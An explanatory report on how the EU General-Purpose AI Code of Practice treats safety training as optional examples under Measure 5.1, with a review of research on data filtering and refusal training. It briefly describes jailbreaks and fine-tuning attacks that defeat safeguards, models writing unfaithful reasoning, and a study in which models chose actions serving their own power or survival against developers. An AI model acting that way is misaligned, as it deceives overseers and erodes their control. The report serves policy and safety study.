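# Alignment and safety training in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: examples, obligations and the discretion of signatories

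## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and safety training

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Since 2 August 2025 the Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with heavier duties for providers of the most advanced ones.

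The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to those duties, on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to identifying the large-scale dangers their models pose and reducing them by "appropriate" means. One example the chapter gives is safety training, in which a developer changes a model's training to alter what it knows or how it behaves.

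### The duty to mitigate systemic risk

The legal duty behind the chapter is in Article 55(1) of the Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the official text, lists three more duties. Providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Article does not list mitigations, so providers may choose how to reduce the risk.

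"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. It covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. A model that could help thousands of untrained people produce a pathogen might pose a systemic risk, while a chatbot that gives someone bad tax advice does not.

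Whether a model falls under Article 55 depends largely on how much computation was used to train it. A model is covered if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, the threshold still applies, but the Commission must adjust it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Computation is a rough proxy for capability because a developer with more efficient methods can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations. The Commission's power to designate models partly makes up for this.

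A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. The Act's exemptions for models published under an open-source licence do not cover models with systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these rules unchanged, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law that shows no change to Articles 51, 52, 53 or 55.

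Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), while providers of newer models have had to comply from the start. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026.

### What signing the Code does and does not do

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code after consulting model providers, academics and civil society groups. It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for the small group of providers whose models pose systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten Commitments, each stating an aim, and under them Measures that specify what signatories will do.

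No company has to sign the Code, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. But a company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show by other adequate means that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a non-signatory must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code.

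Article 55(2) reserves the "presumption of conformity" for companies that comply with a European harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Authorities must start by assuming that such a company meets the obligations the standard covers. Signatories of the Code do not gain this presumption, though commentators often write that they do. A code of practice has a weaker effect. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers "may rely on" a code "to demonstrate compliance". The parallel rule for ordinary general-purpose models, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, makes the same distinction. When the Code took effect, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

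In the chapter's opening objectives, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that has carried out every Measure therefore has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still conclude that its mitigations fall short of what Article 55 requires.

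A code needs a favourable assessment before providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The original Act also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union". The Act did not define that phrase, but it might have made the Code the reference for every provider, signatory or not. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed this power by replacing the paragraph that contained it. The Commission can still write common rules of its own if a code proves inadequate, but it can no longer make this Code a general requirement by approving it.

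### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller or more specialised firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The number has fallen from the 26 first signatories that Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted on 1 August 2025.

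xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It announced that decision on 31 July 2025, as reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). On transparency and copyright it must show compliance in some other way. On the subject of safety training, though, its undertakings are the same as those of Google or OpenAI.

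Meta announced before the first list of signatories came out that it would not sign, and it was still not on the list in September 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing. Any of these companies that provides a systemic-risk model in the EU has the same duty to mitigate as a signatory, and must make its own case to the Commission that it has done so.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies the safety chapter affects in practice. Many signatories are small, and a provider that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model does not have to adopt it. If such a provider adopts the chapter voluntarily, the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover. The commitments on safety mitigation matter mainly for the few companies that train the largest models.

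### The four risks that every signatory must consider

Under Measure 2.1 of the chapter, signatories identify systemic risks in two ways. They work through a structured process of their own, drawing on incident reports, information about similar models and other evidence, to find the risks that their particular model could pose. Whatever that process turns up, they must also consider four "specified systemic risks", which the drafters set out in Appendix 1.4:

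- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model could make it easier to carry out attacks or cause accidents with such weapons or materials, or make the results worse.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
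- Harmful manipulation: a model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories have less freedom with these four risks than with those they identify themselves. For each of the four, they must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

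The four risks also call for different remedies. Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns usually involve a person who wants the model's help, so an obvious response is to train the model to decline. Loss of control has more to do with the model's own tendencies, such as whether it deceives the people who oversee it. Training a model to decline dangerous requests does little to change those tendencies.

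### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm thereby reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. This is what "self-supervision" means in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, and it learns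 dangerous knowledge in the same way if the text contains any. Safety training can therefore begin at this stage with data filtering, in which the developer removes selected material, such as technical papers on enhancing pathogens, before the model can learn from it.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given a question about growing a dangerous bacterium, it may produce an answer, a list of similar questions or an argument from an internet forum, depending on what usually follows such a question in its data. The second stage, fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good responses, and often also has it produce its own responses, which people, other models or automatic checks score. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most safety training takes place at this stage and uses the same methods as the training that makes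 the model helpful. For refusal training, the developer includes requests for help with, say, a nerve agent, and rewards the model for declining them. This kind of fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour but may leave the underlying knowledge in place, whereas data filtering aims to keep the model from learning it at all. Both change the model itself. A separate program that scans a user's messages and blocks some of them may serve the same purpose, but it is not part of training because it leaves the model unchanged.

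The Code requires signatories to implement "appropriate" safety mitigations. Measure 5.1 lists data filtering and fine-tuning a model to refuse requests as examples of such mitigations. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the safety chapter can give the impression that the Code requires both, because it states that safety measures "must be integrated throughout the model's lifecycle" and includes filtering and refusal training among those measures.

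## How the Code lists safety training as an example

Measure 5.1 has two sentences, and only the first creates a duty. It commits signatories to implementing safety mitigations "that are appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. The second sentence, which begins "Examples of safety mitigations are", lists eight, including data filtering and refusal training. Because the Measure mentions these two only as examples, a signatory that uses neither has not breached it for that reason alone.

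### The binding sentence

The drafters, Samwald and colleagues, use "commit to" in the chapter's Commitments and "will" in its Measures, and both express a firm undertaking. In Measure 5.1, signatories undertake to achieve a result, which is that their mitigations must be appropriate. The chapter's Glossary defines "appropriate" partly as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, which under Commitment 5 is to ensure that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The sentence in Measure 5.1 that requires appropriate mitigations does not specify a method for achieving this.

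The Code does require the mitigations to be sufficiently robust under "adversarial pressure", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat them, and it mentions two kinds. In jailbreaking, a user phrases a request so that the model complies despite its training. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further until it stops refusing. The word "including" introduces the robustness requirement, and the Glossary defines what follows that word as "the minimum required by the term referred to", though the term may also cover things that are not named. A mitigation that is not sufficiently robust is therefore not appropriate, whatever its other merits.

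The Glossary's definitions also cover grammatical variations, so "include" and "includes" work the same way. The Glossary has no entry for "examples", "such as" or "e.g.", so these terms keep their ordinary meaning, and the items they introduce are not required. If the drafters had written "appropriate safety mitigations, including data filtering and refusal training", both methods would have been compulsory.

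### The eight examples

Some of the eight examples are training-time methods, which change the model itself through its training data or further training. Others leave the model unchanged and control what surrounds it.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | What it does | Training-time method? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filtering and cleaning training data | Keeps selected material out of the data | Yes |
| 2. Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Checks what users send and what the model returns | No |
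| 3. Changing the model's behaviour | Makes the model refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully | Usually |
| 4. Staging access | Limits who can use the model at first, or delays publication of its parameters | No |
| 5. Offering tools to other actors | Helps others to reduce the risks that the model creates | No |
| 6. High-assurance quantitative guarantees | Gives strong numerical assurance about how the model will behave | Possibly |
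| 7. Safe ecosystems of AI agents | Identifies models, governs how they communicate and tracks incidents | No |
| 8. Other emerging mitigations | Makes a model's reasoning transparent, for instance, or stops it from subverting other safeguards | Possibly |

The Code's example of data to filter is data that could give a model undesirable propensities, "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", although public discussion of filtering mostly concerns dangerous knowledge. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and it is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached the answer. A model that learns from such examples may write misleading reasoning, which makes it harder to supervise. Data filtering, the first item on the list, is therefore relevant to loss of control as well as to weapons and cyberattacks.

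The third item is broader than refusal training. It covers any change to the model's behaviour "in the interests of safety" and mentions fine-tuning a model to refuse only as an example. Training a model to be honest with the people who oversee it would also fit. So would some changes that involve no training, such as adding a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Even a signatory that relies on the third item doesn't have to train its model to refuse, because the drafters mention "unhelpful responses" as an alternative.

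A company could carry out the sixth and eighth items with or without training. To obtain a quantitative guarantee, it might train the model so that its behaviour is easier to verify, or place the model inside a separate system that blocks anything outside set limits. The drafters give no example of such a guarantee. To make the model's reasoning more transparent, the company could train the model to write legibly or build a tool that analyses the reasoning from outside. The eighth item also keeps the list open, because methods invented after the Code came out can count as "emerging" mitigations.

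"And/or" before the last item means that a signatory may use one, several or all of the examples, but using all eight would not guarantee compliance. The drafters wrote "examples of safety mitigations" without the word "appropriate", so a method can be on the list and still be the wrong choice for a particular model. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* similarly describes the listed methods as ones that "may be appropriate".

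### How other lists in the chapter work

Other lists in the chapter do impose duties. The strictest concerns security mitigations, which protect a model from theft, leakage and unauthorised access. Measure 6.2 requires signatories to implement appropriate security mitigations, "including" those in Appendix 4, which makes the appendix a minimum. Each entry gives an objective and a method for achieving it. For example, to prevent unauthorised access to a model's parameters in storage and in transit, signatories encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. A signatory may use a different method, for instance if its digital infrastructure is unusual, but that method must achieve the same objective. The signatory must also justify it in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks and mitigations that it gives the AI Office.

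Measure 5.1 has no such objectives. A signatory that decides against data filtering has to show that the mitigations it did choose are appropriate, but they don't have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They could, for instance, restrict access to a small group of vetted laboratories.

Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after its release, has a weaker list of eleven methods, including collecting feedback from users, paying outsiders who find flaws and watching public forums for signs of misuse. The drafters call these methods examples too, but they add that a signatory's monitoring will "take into account the exemplary methods listed below". A signatory must therefore consider the listed methods, but it may reject any of them. Measure 5.1 does not require signatories even to consider its examples.

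Measure 8.1 works in the opposite direction and offers signatories some certainty. It requires them to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and then describes an arrangement in four parts:

- a board committee or independent body that oversees risk management
- executives who own the risks that their part of the business creates
- a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who supports and monitors the work
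- someone who provides assurance to the board, such as a head of internal audit

A signatory that adopts all four parts, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. This presumption covers only one Measure of the Code and is separate from the "presumption of conformity" that the AI Act attaches to harmonised standards. A company that organises itself differently can still comply, but it has to show that it has fulfilled the Measure. The Code contains no similar presumption for safety mitigations, such as one that a signatory fulfils Measure 5.1 if it filters its training data, trains the model to refuse and monitors its outputs. A signatory that does all three therefore has no assurance that it has done enough.

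The examples in Measure 5.1 therefore do not bind a signatory or protect it. Measures 3.2 and 8.3 use the same bare form to list examples of ways to evaluate a model and of signs that a company has a healthy risk culture, respectively. Where the drafters wanted an example to set a benchmark, they said so. In Appendix 3.4, on the time that evaluators need, they add that at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

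### Literal, systematic and purposive interpretation

EU lawyers look beyond the wording of a provision when they interpret it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, applies the usual methods to Commitment 8. Literal interpretation looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation at the surrounding text and related law, and teleological (purposive) interpretation at the provision's purpose. The report also considers general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that interpreters should prefer a reading that makes a provision effective. It covers only Commitment 8, so it does not resolve any questions about safety mitigations, but lawyers can apply the same methods to Measure 5.1.

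On a literal reading, the training methods are optional. Under Commitment 5, signatories implement mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle", a phrase that determines when mitigations must be in place but leaves open which ones. The lifecycle includes development, so the duty already applies while a company is training its model. The company could meet it at that stage without using these training methods, by limiting which employees can use the unfinished model and monitoring what they do with it.

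The comparison with the other lists is a systematic argument for the literal reading. Recital (f), one of the chapter's introductory statements of principle, also supports that reading. In it, Samwald and colleagues write that if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient "alternative means", this should count as an advance in the state of the art. A fixed list of compulsory methods would fit badly with that principle.

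Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report lists the topics on which the signatory intends the model to refuse instructions. The drafters evidently expected most models to refuse some things, which slightly supports the idea that refusal training is normal. But the measure only requires reporting, and a company can produce refusals with a system prompt instead. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes the limitations of the signatory's mitigations. The drafters' example is that training on undesirable behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. So they knew that a training method could have a safety drawback, which is a reason not to require such training in every case.

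In recital (i), the signatories recognise that purposive interpretation is "particularly important" because AI develops so quickly, and that they must interpret every Measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That objective is neutral between methods, so a company that reduces a risk to an acceptable level with access limits and output filters has met it without training-time methods.

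In some cases, however, the purpose greatly narrows the choice. Suppose a company wants to publish the parameters of a model that could help people make a pathogen. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the company's filters, so the company has to reduce the risk in the model itself or not release it in this form. It may find that only a training-time method would be adequate. The word "appropriate" in the binding sentence would then require it to use one, but an unlisted method would also meet the requirement if it worked.

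Even if the list is optional, it has a practical use, which answers a possible objection based on *effet utile* that a list without any obligation would be pointless. It establishes that data filtering, for instance, counts as a safety mitigation under Commitment 5, so a signatory that relies on it does not have to argue the point. Proportionality also weighs against reading the list as compulsory. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a Measure should be suitable and necessary for its aim and should not impose an excessive burden. A duty to filter training data regardless of the risk would fail the necessity test whenever other mitigations were enough.

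All three methods of interpretation thus lead to the same result for the list, but under the purposive method the binding sentence can sometimes require a measure that the list only suggests. The AI Office can influence when that happens, because Recital (i) also provides that the chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore publish its view of what is appropriate for a given risk without changing the list.

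### How the wording changed between drafts

Earlier drafts have no legal force, but they show which alternatives the drafters tried. The Commission announced the first in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024, and the chairs gave participants two weeks to comment. This draft covered safety and security mitigations in a single measure, Measure 12. According to the law firm RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, providers had to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level", and the safety mitigations were behavioural modifications to a model, safeguards for deploying it in a system, and other safety tools. Behavioural modifications would cover refusal training, but the category is much broader than any one method.

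The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 reported that some respondents wanted more detail on which safety mitigations the Code required. It gave safety mitigations their own Commitment and introduced an early version of the present list. Under Measure 11.1, signatories "are encouraged to consider implementing" six kinds of mitigation, including data filtering and fine-tuning a model to refuse. The drafters explained that they had tried to add detail while allowing for a field that was still developing. The second draft was more specific than the first about what a company might do, but a signatory could have met Measure 11.1 by considering the six mitigations and using none of them. The Commitment above it still required mitigations that reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

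The second draft introduced its list with "include, but are not limited to". Under the final Code's Glossary, "include" would have indicated a minimum, but the sentence would still not have been binding because it also said "encouraged to consider". The drafters removed both phrases before the final text.

The third draft, from 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), used a much stronger verb. Under this draft, signatories "shall, as necessary", implement technical safety mitigations to reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels. It listed seven kinds of mitigation after the words "such as". The seventh, infrastructure for AI agents, was new. In their summary of changes, the drafters called the additions "additional, optional safety mitigations for Signatories to consider". They did not mention the stronger verb, but the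 word "optional" shows that they did not think the verb made the listed methods compulsory.

The final text combines a firm verb, "will implement", with a list that is more clearly illustrative than before, because "Examples of safety mitigations are" now begins a separate sentence. The drafters also made some changes of substance:

- They added robustness under adversarial pressure to the binding sentence.
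- They extended the item on data filtering to unfaithful chains of thought, and the item on behaviour to unhelpful responses.
- They moved several ways of releasing a model in stages, which had been in a separate Measure, into the item on access.
- They added the eighth item, for emerging mitigations.

The duty to mitigate became firmer over the eight months of drafting, but none of the three versions that contain the list made data filtering or refusal training mandatory.

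After complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive, the third draft, of March 2025, set a general security goal and gave "illustrative examples" of ways to meet it, much as it did for safety. In the final text the drafters let signatories define their own security goal, but turned the security examples into the default list in Appendix 4, from which a signatory can depart only by finding an equivalent. They left the safety list as examples, which is probably the best evidence from the drafting history that the examples in Measure 5.1 are optional by design.

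### What companies and civil society asked for

Industry pressed for flexibility, and had some leverage because signing the Code is voluntary. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, which covers the third draft, mentions that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version.

Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register show in detail what Microsoft wanted. Neither paper names its author, but the register entry, the Bundestag's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), attributes both to Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. The subsidiary sent the first paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, after the second draft of the Code, and the second on 8 April 2025, after the third draft.

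In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures". It argued that detailed rules would lock in safety and security practices that were changing rapidly. It cited as examples a target for the share of engineering hours that companies spend on testing and the instructions for protecting stored model parameters. It did not object to the list of safety mitigations, which the second draft only encouraged signatories to consider.

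Microsoft did not object to the list in the second paper either, even though the verb had changed to "shall". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* mentions the Commitment on safety mitigations only as one of several that overlap and should be merged. Microsoft mainly asked for external assessment to be voluntary and for more flexibility in how companies monitor released models. It came closest to discussing training methods in its comments on the Code's separate documentation form, which included a duty to describe how a company deals with harmful content in its training data. Microsoft asked the drafters to limit this duty to material that a company can feasibly detect and that is clearly unsuitable, such as child sexual abuse material. This request was about disclosure, and a company can resist a duty to describe its data filtering while accepting filtering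 as a method.

Twelve digital industry associations were also dissatisfied with the third draft. In an open letter, they called it an encouraging but "still insufficient" step and complained about the burden of reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

Civil society groups, by contrast, wanted stricter wording. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft, including one in the sentence that introduced the safety mitigations, and asked the drafters to replace such permissive language with firm requirements. The drafters made that sentence firmer in the third draft but still left the choice of method to signatories. They did not say whether CAIDP's comments were the reason for the change. CAIDP thought the third draft as a whole had moved further from the spirit of the AI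 Act on transparency and fundamental rights.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement that the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter issued with the final text. They described several rounds of drafting with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not say what the trade-offs were or why they tightened the list for security and not the one for safety. A likely reason is that encryption and access control are established techniques, whereas in December 2024 the drafters had described AI risk mitigation as a field still in development.

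The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology changes. A future version could therefore turn one of the examples into a requirement. That version would not automatically bind the companies that have signed the present Code, since the preamble to the third draft refers to "the need for Signatories to sign such updates".

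## The training methods on the list and how well they work

Measure 5.1 lets signatories choose their safety mitigations, so the value of its examples depends on how well those examples work. Much of the best public evidence on the training methods has appeared since the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The evidence is strongest for filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data and weaker for changing a model's tendencies, partly because training can improve a model's test results without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

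### Training among the other kinds of mitigation

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models. Its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published ten days before the Code, sorts mitigations into five types, most of which correspond to examples in Measure 5.1.

| Type of mitigation | How it reduces risk | Closest examples in Measure 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
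| Capability limitation | Keeps the model from having dangerous knowledge or abilities | Data filtering (1) |
| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when it acts on its own | Changing the model's behaviour (3) |
| Detection and intervention | Spots harmful use or misbehaviour and responds, for instance by blocking an answer | Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs (2) |
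| Access control | Limits who can use the model and which outside systems it can reach | Staging access (4) |
| Supporting ecosystem | Gives governments and other organisations information and tools for their own defence | Tools for other actors (5), safe ecosystems of AI agents (7) |

Capability limitation and behavioural alignment both change the model itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members usually combine several types of mitigation. Because methods for limiting capabilities are still uncertain, members rely more on safeguards added after training, which they find easier to implement and assess.

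Training also makes up a small part of what governments and researchers have proposed. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, including the third draft of the Code, and sorts them into 23 subcategories, one of which is "Model alignment".

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

To filter training data, a developer decides what the model should not learn and builds a classifier, a program that scores each document by how likely it is to contain that material. The developer then removes the documents that score above a threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text, such as ordinary biology. A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so it helps to select the ones that need closer inspection with a check that uses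 little compute.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for knowledge related to biological threats. A keyword list cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reviewed the rest. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the full data and some on filtered data. In their strictest version, they skipped the second check and removed every document the keyword list had flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

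The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored at chance when they had no answer options to compare. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from how the options are written.

Further training on dangerous material usually defeats earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustment to the parameters), but the filtered models also resisted this, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biological text. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Resistance to further training matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer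 can't stop people from training their own copies.

However, filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered dangerous questions well. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence they tested withstood their strongest attack. They added that 10,000 steps is not many for an attacker who already has the skill and equipment to run 100. They thought such an attacker may find it harder to obtain good data than to run more steps.

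A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness. It could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and then give vetted researchers access to a separate database on the subject. The model could then help those researchers without making the knowledge available to everyone else.

Anthropic got a more modest result when it tested filtering on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. It answered 30.8% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained without filtering. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The filtered model showed no significant loss in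 other subjects. But since even the unfiltered model did little better than chance, the experiment is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

Chen and colleagues also found it hard to predict whether a filter would work. The classifier that best separated harmful from harmless documents in their tests needed too much compute to run on the whole training set, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspected that their artificial test documents differed too much from real ones. A signatory that reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that its model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

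A dangerous passage may sit inside an otherwise harmless document, such as a long review of virology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. The models were too small to show real dangerous capabilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the models' knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

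They measured the effect as a "compute slowdown", which compares the computation used for the filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model needed only about one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. If that trend continued, filtering would work even better on the largest commercial models, but those are far bigger than any model in the experiment.

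The Frontier Model Forum raises two problems that better classifiers would not fully solve. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, so removing all of it would make a model worse at tasks such as vaccine research or defending computer networks. A capable model may also work out dangerous information from harmless facts that remain in the data. This second problem probably grows as models get better at reasoning. The public experiments provide little evidence about it because they used small models and mostly tested factual recall.

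Developers do filter training data. OpenAI wrote in a model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model with downloadable parameters.

### Filtering out bad tendencies

There is less reason to expect filtering to work on the Code's own example, data that teaches undesirable propensities such as unfaithful reasoning. Precise facts, such as a laboratory technique, appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily reconstruct them. But a model can pick up tendencies such as rudeness or dishonesty from many kinds of text, because they don't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues proposed this distinction to explain why their filter worked, whereas earlier filters for toxic language sometimes produced models that were easier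 to misuse. A model may also need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

A later experiment tested whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. The internet contains a lot of text about machines that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model that has learned to expect this of AI might behave the same way when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with different amounts of such text. They then gave each version scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes.

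The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Leaving that discussion in and adding artificial documents about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9%, although the additions made up only about 1% of the training data. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% with filtering and 6% with the added documents. General ability fell by at most four percentage points.

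Further training to make the models safe and helpful narrowed the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The fourth version, trained with extra documents about AI behaving badly, also did better than the unfiltered model after the same further training, which fits the idea that some exposure to bad behaviour helps.

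OpenAI then tried the method on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models from 2025. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of the model, trained on documents about well-behaved AI, documents about misbehaving AI or neither. Each version then received training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions of Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted on its own, training on documents about well-behaved AI had no consistent advantage over training on documents about misbehaving AI.

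The two experiments show that training data can change a model's answers on a questionnaire, but they leave it doubtful that the change carries over to real work. Neither experiment tested the Code's own example, which is filtering out unfaithful reasoning. That would be harder than filtering out articles about AI, which a classifier can recognise from the text alone. A misleading explanation can look just like an honest one, so the developer also has to know how the model reached its answer.

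### Refusal training

Developers have three main ways to teach a model to refuse, and they usually combine them.

**Supervised examples.** The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal, and trains the model to predict the refusal token by token, the way it learned to predict ordinary text. The set also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, including some requests that look dangerous, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions a sensitive subject.

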